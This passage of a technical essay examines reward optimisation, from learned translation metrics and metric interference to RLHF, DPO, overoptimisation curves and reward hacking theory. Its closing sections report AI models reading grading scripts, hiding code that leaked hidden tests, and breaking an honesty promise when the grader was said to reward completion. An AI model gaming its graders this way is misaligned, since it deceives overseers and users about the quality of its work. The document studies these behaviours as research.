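Compared with training on ROUGE, training on the learned reward gave a lower ROUGE-L but clearly better human ratings (p = 0.0057). Böhm and colleagues capped the summaries from the learned-reward system at about the length of those from the ROUGE-trained system, so length is unlikely to explain the improvement. Part of it probably came from less repetition, since six of the 20 summaries from the ROUGE-trained system contained redundant sentences, compared with only two from the learned-reward system.

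In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) used BLEURT as the reward for training a translation system. BLEURT is a neural network that compares a translation with a reference and was trained partly on human ratings. They generated ten candidate translations of each source sentence and trained the system to prefer the one with the highest BLEURT score over the one with the lowest. Crowd workers then compared the new system with the original on 50 sentences per language pair, with three workers per sentence and a majority vote. The workers judged against the reference, so they did not need to know the source language. Their criteria included coverage, which is how much of the source's meaning survives, and adequacy, which is how relevant the translation is to the source.

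| Into English from | BLEU | BLEURT | Coverage better / worse | Adequacy better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 → 28.94 | 0.167 → 0.195 | 23% / 12% | 21% / 19% |
| Russian | 34.20 → 33.07 | 0.086 → 0.155 | 25% / 18% | 26% / 19% |
| Japanese | 28.81 → 20.75 | 0.154 → 0.202 | 22% / 20% | 26% / 29% |

The raters found no clear decline in the Japanese translations, although a loss of eight BLEU points would normally suggest a much worse system. BLEU also falls when a system rewords a sentence correctly. Shu and colleagues inspected 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 better than before, 10 similar and 5 worse, though they were assessing their own system.

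The evidence that BLEURT training improved the translations is weaker. Over the three language pairs, coverage was better in 23% of comparisons and worse in 17%, or about 34 wins and 26 losses, a split that chance would often produce. Systems trained on a smoothed version of BLEU did at least as well against the original, with coverage better in 22% and worse in 16%, and adequacy better in 26% and worse in 16%. The study therefore shows that a large fall in BLEU can be harmless, but not that BLEURT is the better reward.

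### Universal translations

A learned metric can also fail much worse than BLEU. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used minimum risk training to optimise several metrics in turn. When they trained an English–German system on BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15% and its BLEU score fell to zero. The system translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences as the same rambling German sentence praising a hotel's location and staff, and gave another 386 a nearly identical translation.

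Yan and colleagues call these outputs *universal translations* because they score well against any reference. BLEURT does not use the source sentence. It scored the hotel sentence 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Training on BARTScore, a metric based on the probability a language model assigns to a text, led a German–English system to produce long repetitions of "Mallorca!" The study had no human raters, but these translations are clearly useless.

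Yan and colleagues suggest that the problem comes partly from the data. The translation corpus contained many hotel reviews, so the translation model could easily produce such sentences. BLEURT was trained on related data, including many synthetic examples, and gave these sentences high scores.

Translation direction may explain why this collapse differs from the results of Shu and colleagues, who translated only into English. Yan and colleagues also found BLEURT training stable when translating into English, and other learned metrics rose along with BLEURT. Their German–English system reached its best BLEURT score after 100 steps, while the English–German system's score kept rising until step 5,750, by which time its output was about hotels. The two studies also used different versions of BLEURT and different training losses.

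Two changes prevented the collapse. The first gave the likelihood loss 40% to 60% of the weight, which restrains the translator as it restrained the summariser. The second combined BLEURT with either BERTScore, which compares the words of the two texts using a language model's representations, or COMET, another metric trained on human ratings. A universal translation would then have to score well on both metrics. The outputs had an entropy of 6.58 bits with BLEURT alone, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences, and 11.55 bits with either combination, the value when all 3,003 outputs are different.

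Combining BLEURT with COMET also raised the score on a third metric, UniTE, by about 14.5%. UniTE and COMET are built on the same pretrained language model and may share its errors, so this gain is not independent evidence of better translations.

### Selecting with one metric and judging with another

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) named this problem *metric interference* in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. It occurs when developers use the same metric, or related ones, both to build a system and to evaluate it. Many researchers try to avoid it by evaluating with a different metric, but this works only if the two metrics make different mistakes.

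Suppose a metric's score is the sum of a translation's true quality, an error that it shares with a second metric, and an error of its own. Let the three parts vary independently between candidates, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The second metric adds its own separate error to the same quality and shared error. If a system generates 20 candidates and returns the one with the highest score on the first metric, the average changes are:

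| Measure | Average gain from selection |
|---|---|
| First metric, used for selection | 3.2 |
| Second metric, with a shared error | 2.2 |
| True quality | 1.1 |

The second metric overstates the gain less than the first, but the gain it shows is still twice the real one. Selection improves quality here, and more candidates would improve it further. A universal translation is a different kind of failure, because the metric's error is so large that the highest-scoring output is worthless.

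Pombal and colleagues found similar distortions in minimum Bayes risk decoding, where they used a metric to select one of 20 candidate translations. For English–Chinese, selecting with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 and lowered BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2. Among translations with no change in the character-based metric chrF, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. Selecting with BLEURT also inflated COMET, though less. They found the same inflation when they compared COMET with human scores on another test set.

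The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a major annual competition between translation systems. In 2024, Tower-v2, which selected its outputs with COMET, came first in all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking, but not in the human evaluation. The organisers had based the automatic ranking on two metrics other than COMET.

Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the problem by predicting COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that no metric had selected. The correction left agreement with human rankings at 0.828 in comparisons between Tower-v2 and other systems, and raised it from 0.678 to 0.685 when they compared only the strongest systems. Two other learned metrics did slightly worse than uncorrected COMET, so switching to either would not have helped.

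Selecting with a metric can still produce real improvements. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) generated up to 1,024 translations per sentence and kept the one that a learned metric scored highest. Four bilingual raters scored each model's English–Japanese translations of 50 passages. Human reference translations averaged 73.5 on the same scale.

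| Model size (parameters) | One translation | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The 14-billion-parameter model with selection slightly outscored the 72-billion-parameter model without it, although smaller models never overtook larger ones on BLEU. But for English–Icelandic, BLEU was the better guide. Selection lowered BLEU for every model except the largest, while scores on the learned metrics kept rising. Tan and colleagues found that the models often mixed Chinese and other irrelevant languages into their Icelandic, and the learned metrics did not penalise this.

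### Automatic and human rankings at WMT since 2025

In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the WMT organisers warn that their automatic ranking may favour systems that use a metric to select their outputs, and say that a human ranking will replace it. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi (2025) reports the final results, with ratings by professional annotators who marked the errors in each translation. Human evaluation covered half of the 30 language pairs.

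A companion competition tested the metrics. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large language models ranked whole systems well, but older reference-based metrics did better on individual passages. Training depends on scores for individual outputs, so the metric that ranks systems best is not necessarily the best reward. Böhm and colleagues point out a similar weakness in ROUGE, which ranks summarisers fairly reliably but barely distinguishes good summaries of the same article from mediocre ones.

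*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic judge that gave machine translations corrected by people an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, and translations people wrote from scratch an average rank of 13.3. The corrected versions may be more polished, or the judge may favour text that began as machine output. FACET was submitted before the human ratings were available, and the paper leaves the question open until they are.

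Human raters are an imperfect standard too. *Hy-MT3* (2026) compares its automatic judge with ten human annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English, and the judge ranks fourth of eleven. A single annotator's scores may therefore be no more reliable than a good metric's, which is a reason to use several raters and many sentences.

### Weak metrics, excessive training and insensitive tests

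Insensitive human tests could explain Google's flat ratings and most of the small differences that Shu and colleagues found, but not the drop in readability when summarization models were trained on ROUGE-L. Tests on 50 or 100 articles were enough to detect drops of 4.9 and 2.6 points on a ten-point scale.

A weak metric explains more of the evidence. Scialom and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.13 between ROUGE-L and the readability ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected. Böhm and colleagues got better human ratings by replacing the reward and leaving most of the system unchanged. But a high correlation with human ratings on ordinary outputs is not enough. BLEURT generally agrees with people better than BLEU does, and it still gave high scores to the hotel sentence.

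Excessive optimisation explains why the same ROUGE-L reward produced the least readable summaries when used alone and the most readable when mixed with the likelihood loss. How much optimisation is excessive depends on the metric, so these two explanations overlap. Both restraints that worked for BLEURT fit this account, since one keeps the translator's output close to human-written text and the other makes the metric harder to exploit.

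Researchers would need human ratings of outputs from several points in the same training run to tell whether the metric was weak or the training went on too long. If the ratings rose and then fell, stopping earlier would solve the problem. If they never rose, the metric was a poor guide from the start. None of these studies collected such ratings, although researchers have since run similar experiments on learned reward models for language models.

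## Learned and program-checked rewards in language models

Developers train chat assistants on rewards learned from people's choices between answers, much as Böhm and colleagues did for summaries. The method stacks several surrogates:

1. People compare pairs of answers, and their choices stand in for what they want.
2. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and its score stands in for further human judgement.
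3. The language model trains to raise its average score, minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as.

Like theirs, the reward model usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry* assumption that every answer y to a prompt x has a true reward r(x, y), and that the odds that people prefer y to y′ are e^(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)).

Training looks for a learned reward r̂ that minimises the average of

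ln(1 + e^(−(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l))))

where y_w is the answer the person chose and y_l the one they rejected. This is the logistic loss for two-class problems, with the difference in reward as the margin.

The language model then trains to maximise

E[r̂(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π gives the model's probabilities for its answers, π₀ gives the starting model's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Researchers call π a *policy*. If the model can adopt any probabilities, the best policy is proportional to

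π₀(y|x) e^(r̂(x, y)/β)

If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, the comparisons cover every answer, and the reward model r̂ can be any function, then the r̂ that minimises the loss equals the true reward plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This constant does not affect which policy is best.

Even with an exact reward, the penalised policy does not always choose the best answer. Suppose the starting model produces a bad answer (reward 0) with probability 0.9 and a good answer (reward 1) with probability 0.1. The policy that maximises the penalised objective gives the good answer only 45% of the time with β = 0.5, and 99.96% of the time with β = 0.1. The objective is therefore consistent for expected reward only as β shrinks to zero, but shrinking β to zero also removes the protection against errors in r̂.

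The comparisons can also fail to capture what people want. Suppose 60 of 100 users find answer A slightly better, by one point each, and 40 find B much better, by five points each. B leads by 200 points to 60, but A wins 60% of comparisons, so the fitted reward puts A ahead by ln 1.5, or 0.41. This is a specification gap, so collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

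### Skipping the reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, merges the last two steps. The formula for the best policy can be solved for the reward, which gives β ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the logistic loss cancels the constant and leaves a loss on the language model itself, ln(1 + e^(−m)), with margin

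m = β [ln(π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x)) − ln(π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x))]

The minimiser is the same as for the two-step method if the policy is unrestricted and there are enough comparisons. *Mind the Gap*, mentioned in the first section, warns that this kind of guarantee does not hold for a restricted class of models.

A model can reach the minimum of the loss and still be more likely to write the rejected answer than the preferred one. Long texts can easily differ in probability by a factor of e²⁰. Suppose the starting model is e²⁰ times likelier to write B than A, 75% of people prefer A, and β = 0.1. The implied reward difference should be ln 3, or about 1.1, so training shifts the log-ratio towards A by 1.1/0.1 = 11. B is still e⁹, or about 8,000, times likelier than A. A test that scores the model by its implied rewards would count this pair as learned.

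The loss also depends only on relative probabilities. If A falls from 0.010 to 0.008 while B falls from 0.010 to 0.001, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.59, although the model now writes A, the preferred answer, less often. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared. If every rater prefers A, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the ratio of A's probability to B's grows, for any value of β.

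*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods, which train without a reward model, also get worse when they move too far from the starting model. With GPT-4 as the judge of quality, their win rates rose and then fell along the same type of curve as the scores of models trained on an explicit reward. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

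### Accurate on the data, wrong after training

A reward model can be almost perfect on its training data and still ruin the policy. Suppose there are three kinds of answer to a factual question:

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate, with sources | 0.0999 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, with invented sources | 0.0001 | −1 | 3 |

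The learned reward is wrong only for invented sources, so its average error on the starting model's answers is 0.0004. Among 100,000 comparisons, only about 20 would include such an answer. The formula for the best policy then gives these results:

| β | Accurate | Invented sources | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.2% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
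| 0.4 | 53% | 8% | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 47% | 37% | 1.59 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 95% | 2.91 | −0.91 |

The learned reward rises throughout, while the true reward rises, peaks near β = 0.4 and collapses.

In general, if training multiplies no answer's probability by more than C, the average error on the new policy's answers is at most C times the average error on the old policy's answers. At β = 0.2 the probability of invented sources has grown 9,500-fold, so the average error can rise from 0.0004 to 3.8, as it does here. A low enough error on the data would still guarantee low *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable true reward. For instance, an average error below 0.000001 would force the error on invented sources below 0.01. But language models can write answers far rarer than one in ten thousand, and the rarer the answer, the lower the average error must be, in proportion, to give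 the same guarantee.

Collecting more data from the same source therefore brings slow improvement. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a similar result that Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023. When rewards are linear in known features, the fitted reward converges to the true one, but a policy trained on it can fail. Training on a pessimistic estimate, which lowers the reward for answers that the data cover poorly, succeeds if the data cover the right answers well enough.

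### Proxies that cannot be hacked

One could require that raising the proxy never lowers the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because any set of rooms that scores higher than another under the proxy scores at least as high under the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together.

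The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.6, earns 0.6 on both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.5 earns 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all random policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or they rank all policies in the same order.

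The proof is easiest for a robot that may pick a policy at random at the start and then follow it throughout. If two non-constant rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Suppose the robot follows a mixture of these two, choosing the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both expected rewards pass through every value between their extremes, so any third policy has the same expected proxy reward as the mixture at some λ and the same expected true reward at some λ′. If λ and λ′ differ, a mixture with a probability between them scores higher than the third policy on one reward and lower on the other, which makes the pair hackable. So λ and λ′ must be equal for every policy, and the two rewards give the same ranking.

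The full theorem also covers policies that choose a new action at every step, in environments with finitely many states and actions. It still holds when only policies that score nearly the best on the proxy are considered. If the list of policies is finite, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. A language model is closer to the case where the theorem applies, because it gives every token some probability.

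Unhackability is a much stronger condition than consistency. The logistic loss is consistent for the error rate, but a model can lower its logistic loss while making more mistakes, so the pair would count as hackable. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because training may never visit the policies on which the rewards disagree. They mention an earlier study by Pan and colleagues in which deliberately flawed proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

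*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more forgiving definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs only if the optimised policy earns less true reward than the starting policy. In the three-answer example, β = 0.2 counts as hacking, but β = 0.3 narrowly does not, although it has lost almost all of the gain available at β = 0.4. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a guarantee against this kind of hacking for its method of correcting a reward, but a policy that satisfies the guarantee may be no better than the model before training.

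### When the drift penalty fails

The penalty is supposed to keep the model where the learned reward is reliable, but whether it can depends partly on how often extreme errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as the true utility plus an error. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high learned reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the starting model, but no higher true utility than that model.

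The proof moves a small probability α onto answers whose reward exceeds a huge threshold t. This raises the average reward by about αt and produces a divergence from the starting model of roughly α ln(α/q), where q is that model's probability of such answers. For example, if t is 10,000, raising the average reward by 10 requires an α of about 0.001.

| Probability of a reward above t | q at t = 10,000 | Approximate cost |
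|---|---|---|
| 1/t² (heavy tail) | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | e^(−10,000) | 10 |

Raising t to a million cuts the divergence to less than 0.0002 with the heavy tail, but with the light tail it stays near 10 however large t is. When the tail is heavy, a penalty on divergence therefore hardly discourages a model that almost always behaves normally but very rarely produces an answer with an extremely high score.

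Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the utility and the error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true utility of the best policy grow without bound. The three-answer example shows why independence matters. Its rewards are bounded, so no tail is heavy, but the largest error belongs to the worst answer, so weakening the penalty makes the policy much worse.

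To see whether reward errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores on text from a chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. However, the reward models were small by current standards, and the search covered only short texts. The theorem shows only that bad policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely let both the reward and the divergence grow. Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure.

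### Overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first systematic measurements of overoptimisation, using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and tracked the gold model's score. Doing this with human raters would have been far too expensive.

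They used two methods of optimisation: reinforcement learning, and *best-of-n*, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Writing d for the square root of the divergence from the starting model, they fitted the gold score with

- d(a − b d) for best-of-n,
- d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and is back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

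Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models gave higher peak gold scores, while those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise sooner. Adding a drift penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. The penalty acted like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

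Their curves also rule out the simplest explanation of overoptimisation, which is that the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, as in the metric interference example. Selecting on such a reward would never do harm, but the gold score fell, so the errors must have been larger or differently distributed in the answers that optimisation favoured.

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues proposed one. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a reward model learns from M comparisons, and K is the largest divergence allowed, the gain in true reward is at most

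σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of N independent normal draws is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. Picking it costs a divergence of about ln N, so a budget of K buys at most √(2K). And M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so nothing in the data can justify choosing any other answer.

Adding preference data therefore improves results slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The formula can also be used to decide how far to optimise, since a budget K well above ln(pM) brings no further improvement.

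Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest reward model, the peak gold score fitted the square root of ln M with an R² of 0.992. M (0.571) and √M (0.803) fitted much worse, but ln M fitted almost as well (0.990). The evidence that growth is logarithmically slow is therefore strong, but the square root is well supported only for the larger reward models trained on noiseless labels.

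The theory explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. Its proof assumes that the learned reward equals the average true reward given the data, and optimising such a reward harder never lowers the expected true reward. So the decline must come from reward models that are overconfident where they have little data. The experiment reweighted a fixed pool of answers instead of training a language model, and it used the gold model to find each peak. A developer without a gold model would have to find the peak with fresh human ratings.

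### Rewards checked by programs

For mathematics and code, a program can often score the output by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running unit tests. This removes the reward model and its errors. Training uses the expected-score gradient described for text generators, with a score of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. For an unrestricted model, maximising the expected score has no relaxation gap.

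The specification gap remains because a program can pass the tests without solving the problem, for example by storing the expected outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects evidence that capable models find such shortcuts. Some intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 often looked for the grading script and read it. In METR's pre-release tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

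A different mismatch arises when people let a model try many times and keep any attempt that passes. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, at least one of k tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose one method solves 60% of the problems in a collection, another solves the other 40%, and the model cannot tell in advance which method will work.

| Policy | Success on one try | Success within ten tries |
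|---|---|---|
| Always the first method | 60% | 60% |
| Either method, with equal probability | 50% | 99.9% |

Training on the average score leads to the first policy, which suits a system that gets one try but not one that gets ten. The gradient of the expected best-of-k score is the ordinary gradient multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the model's probability of solving the problem in one try. For k = 10, that factor is 6.3 for a problem the model solves 5% of the time and 0.02 for one it solves half the time, so training on the best-of-k score would concentrate on problems the model rarely solves.

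*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses how training on program-checked rewards narrows a model's strategies. It derives that the probability of each attempt changes in proportion to its current probability times an advantage that also depends on related attempts. Equations of this form are called replicator equations, and biologists use them to model competing populations. A strategy that is common and slightly better than average grows fastest, and an equally good but rare one can fall behind before it has had much chance to spread.

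Preserving variety is useful only if the checker is sound. If 1% of attempts at an otherwise impossible problem exploit a flaw in the tests, the best of 100 attempts will exploit it 63% of the time.

### What the model comes to pursue

Suppose one model writes code to serve its user, another writes whatever it predicts the grader will reward, and the grader rewards exactly what users want. Both models produce the same code in training. In the consistency theorems, risk is the average loss of a model's outputs over some distribution of inputs, so the two models have the same risk under any loss. The theorems therefore cannot be used to distinguish between them, even though the models would behave differently if the grader and the user disagreed.

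Højmark and colleagues devised a way to tell them apart. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets what it believes about the grader guide its behaviour. To measure it, they change the belief:

1. Write thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one behaviour and the user or developer prefers the opposite.
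2. Train one copy of the model on these documents and another on a set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each behaviour occurs.

The documents have to give the parties opposing preferences, because when they described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that the others shared it. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and on short Python tasks it identified the right party each time.

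They then applied it to versions of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish the work only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

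The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds, which Højmark and colleagues use so that rates near 0% or 100% remain comparable. On 14 coding evaluations with neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions in training also followed the grader's preference more often. Their choices changed little when the conflict was between other parties.

The result may be particular to o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on program-checked rewards, and did not find the effect. The training documents may also influence behaviour in other ways. Both sets of documents cut the earlier o3's rate of broken promises well below its original level, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent.

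These findings bear on Alex Turner's argument in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) that reward shapes behaviour without necessarily becoming the model's goal. In the expected-score gradient, reward is only a number that multiplies an update. The update strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action, and that computation need not refer to reward. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of an AI that has learned to grab trash whenever its trash detector responds to something near the centre of its view. Such an AI would earn reward for tidying up without representing reward.

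Recent work on training dynamics makes the idea quantitative with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe selection. If each answer's probability grows in proportion to its reward, the share of answers with a given trait changes by

covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Suppose 10% of a model's attempts involve reasoning about the grader, and these earn 0.7 on average while the rest earn 0.5. The covariance between this trait and reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, and the average reward is 0.52, so the share rises by 0.018 / 0.52, or about 3.5 percentage points, to 13.5% in one step. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a version of the equation on a small simulated policy in which reward depended only on the quality of an action. Traits also spread when they were merely correlated with quality, but traits that no action displayed could not spread.

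This supports Turner's account of the mechanism, since reward reinforces whatever accompanies it. But reasoning about the grader can accompany reward too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no extra reasoning about how to serve some other end.

More varied training may favor reward-seeking over narrower habits, because working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, while a habit such as always using list comprehensions helps only on some. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The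 framework is meant to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause.

The o3 results count against a strong reading of Turner, that models trained this way would not learn to track reward. Højmark and colleagues also describe an Anthropic finding against this reading, in which suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. A weaker reading, that reward does not automatically become the goal, fits the evidence well, because the earlier o3 responded much less to the grader's supposed wishes and Olmo 3 did not show the effect. The experiments don't establish whether the later o3 valued reward for its own sake, because the definition of reward-seeking deliberately includes a model that satisfies its grader to protect some other aim.

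A more accurate grader would close the specification gap on the training tasks but would not determine which of these models training produces. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts what an accurate grader will reward gets full reward, so training has no error to correct. Højmark and colleagues expect the difference between the models to matter most where there is no grader or the grader is easily fooled.
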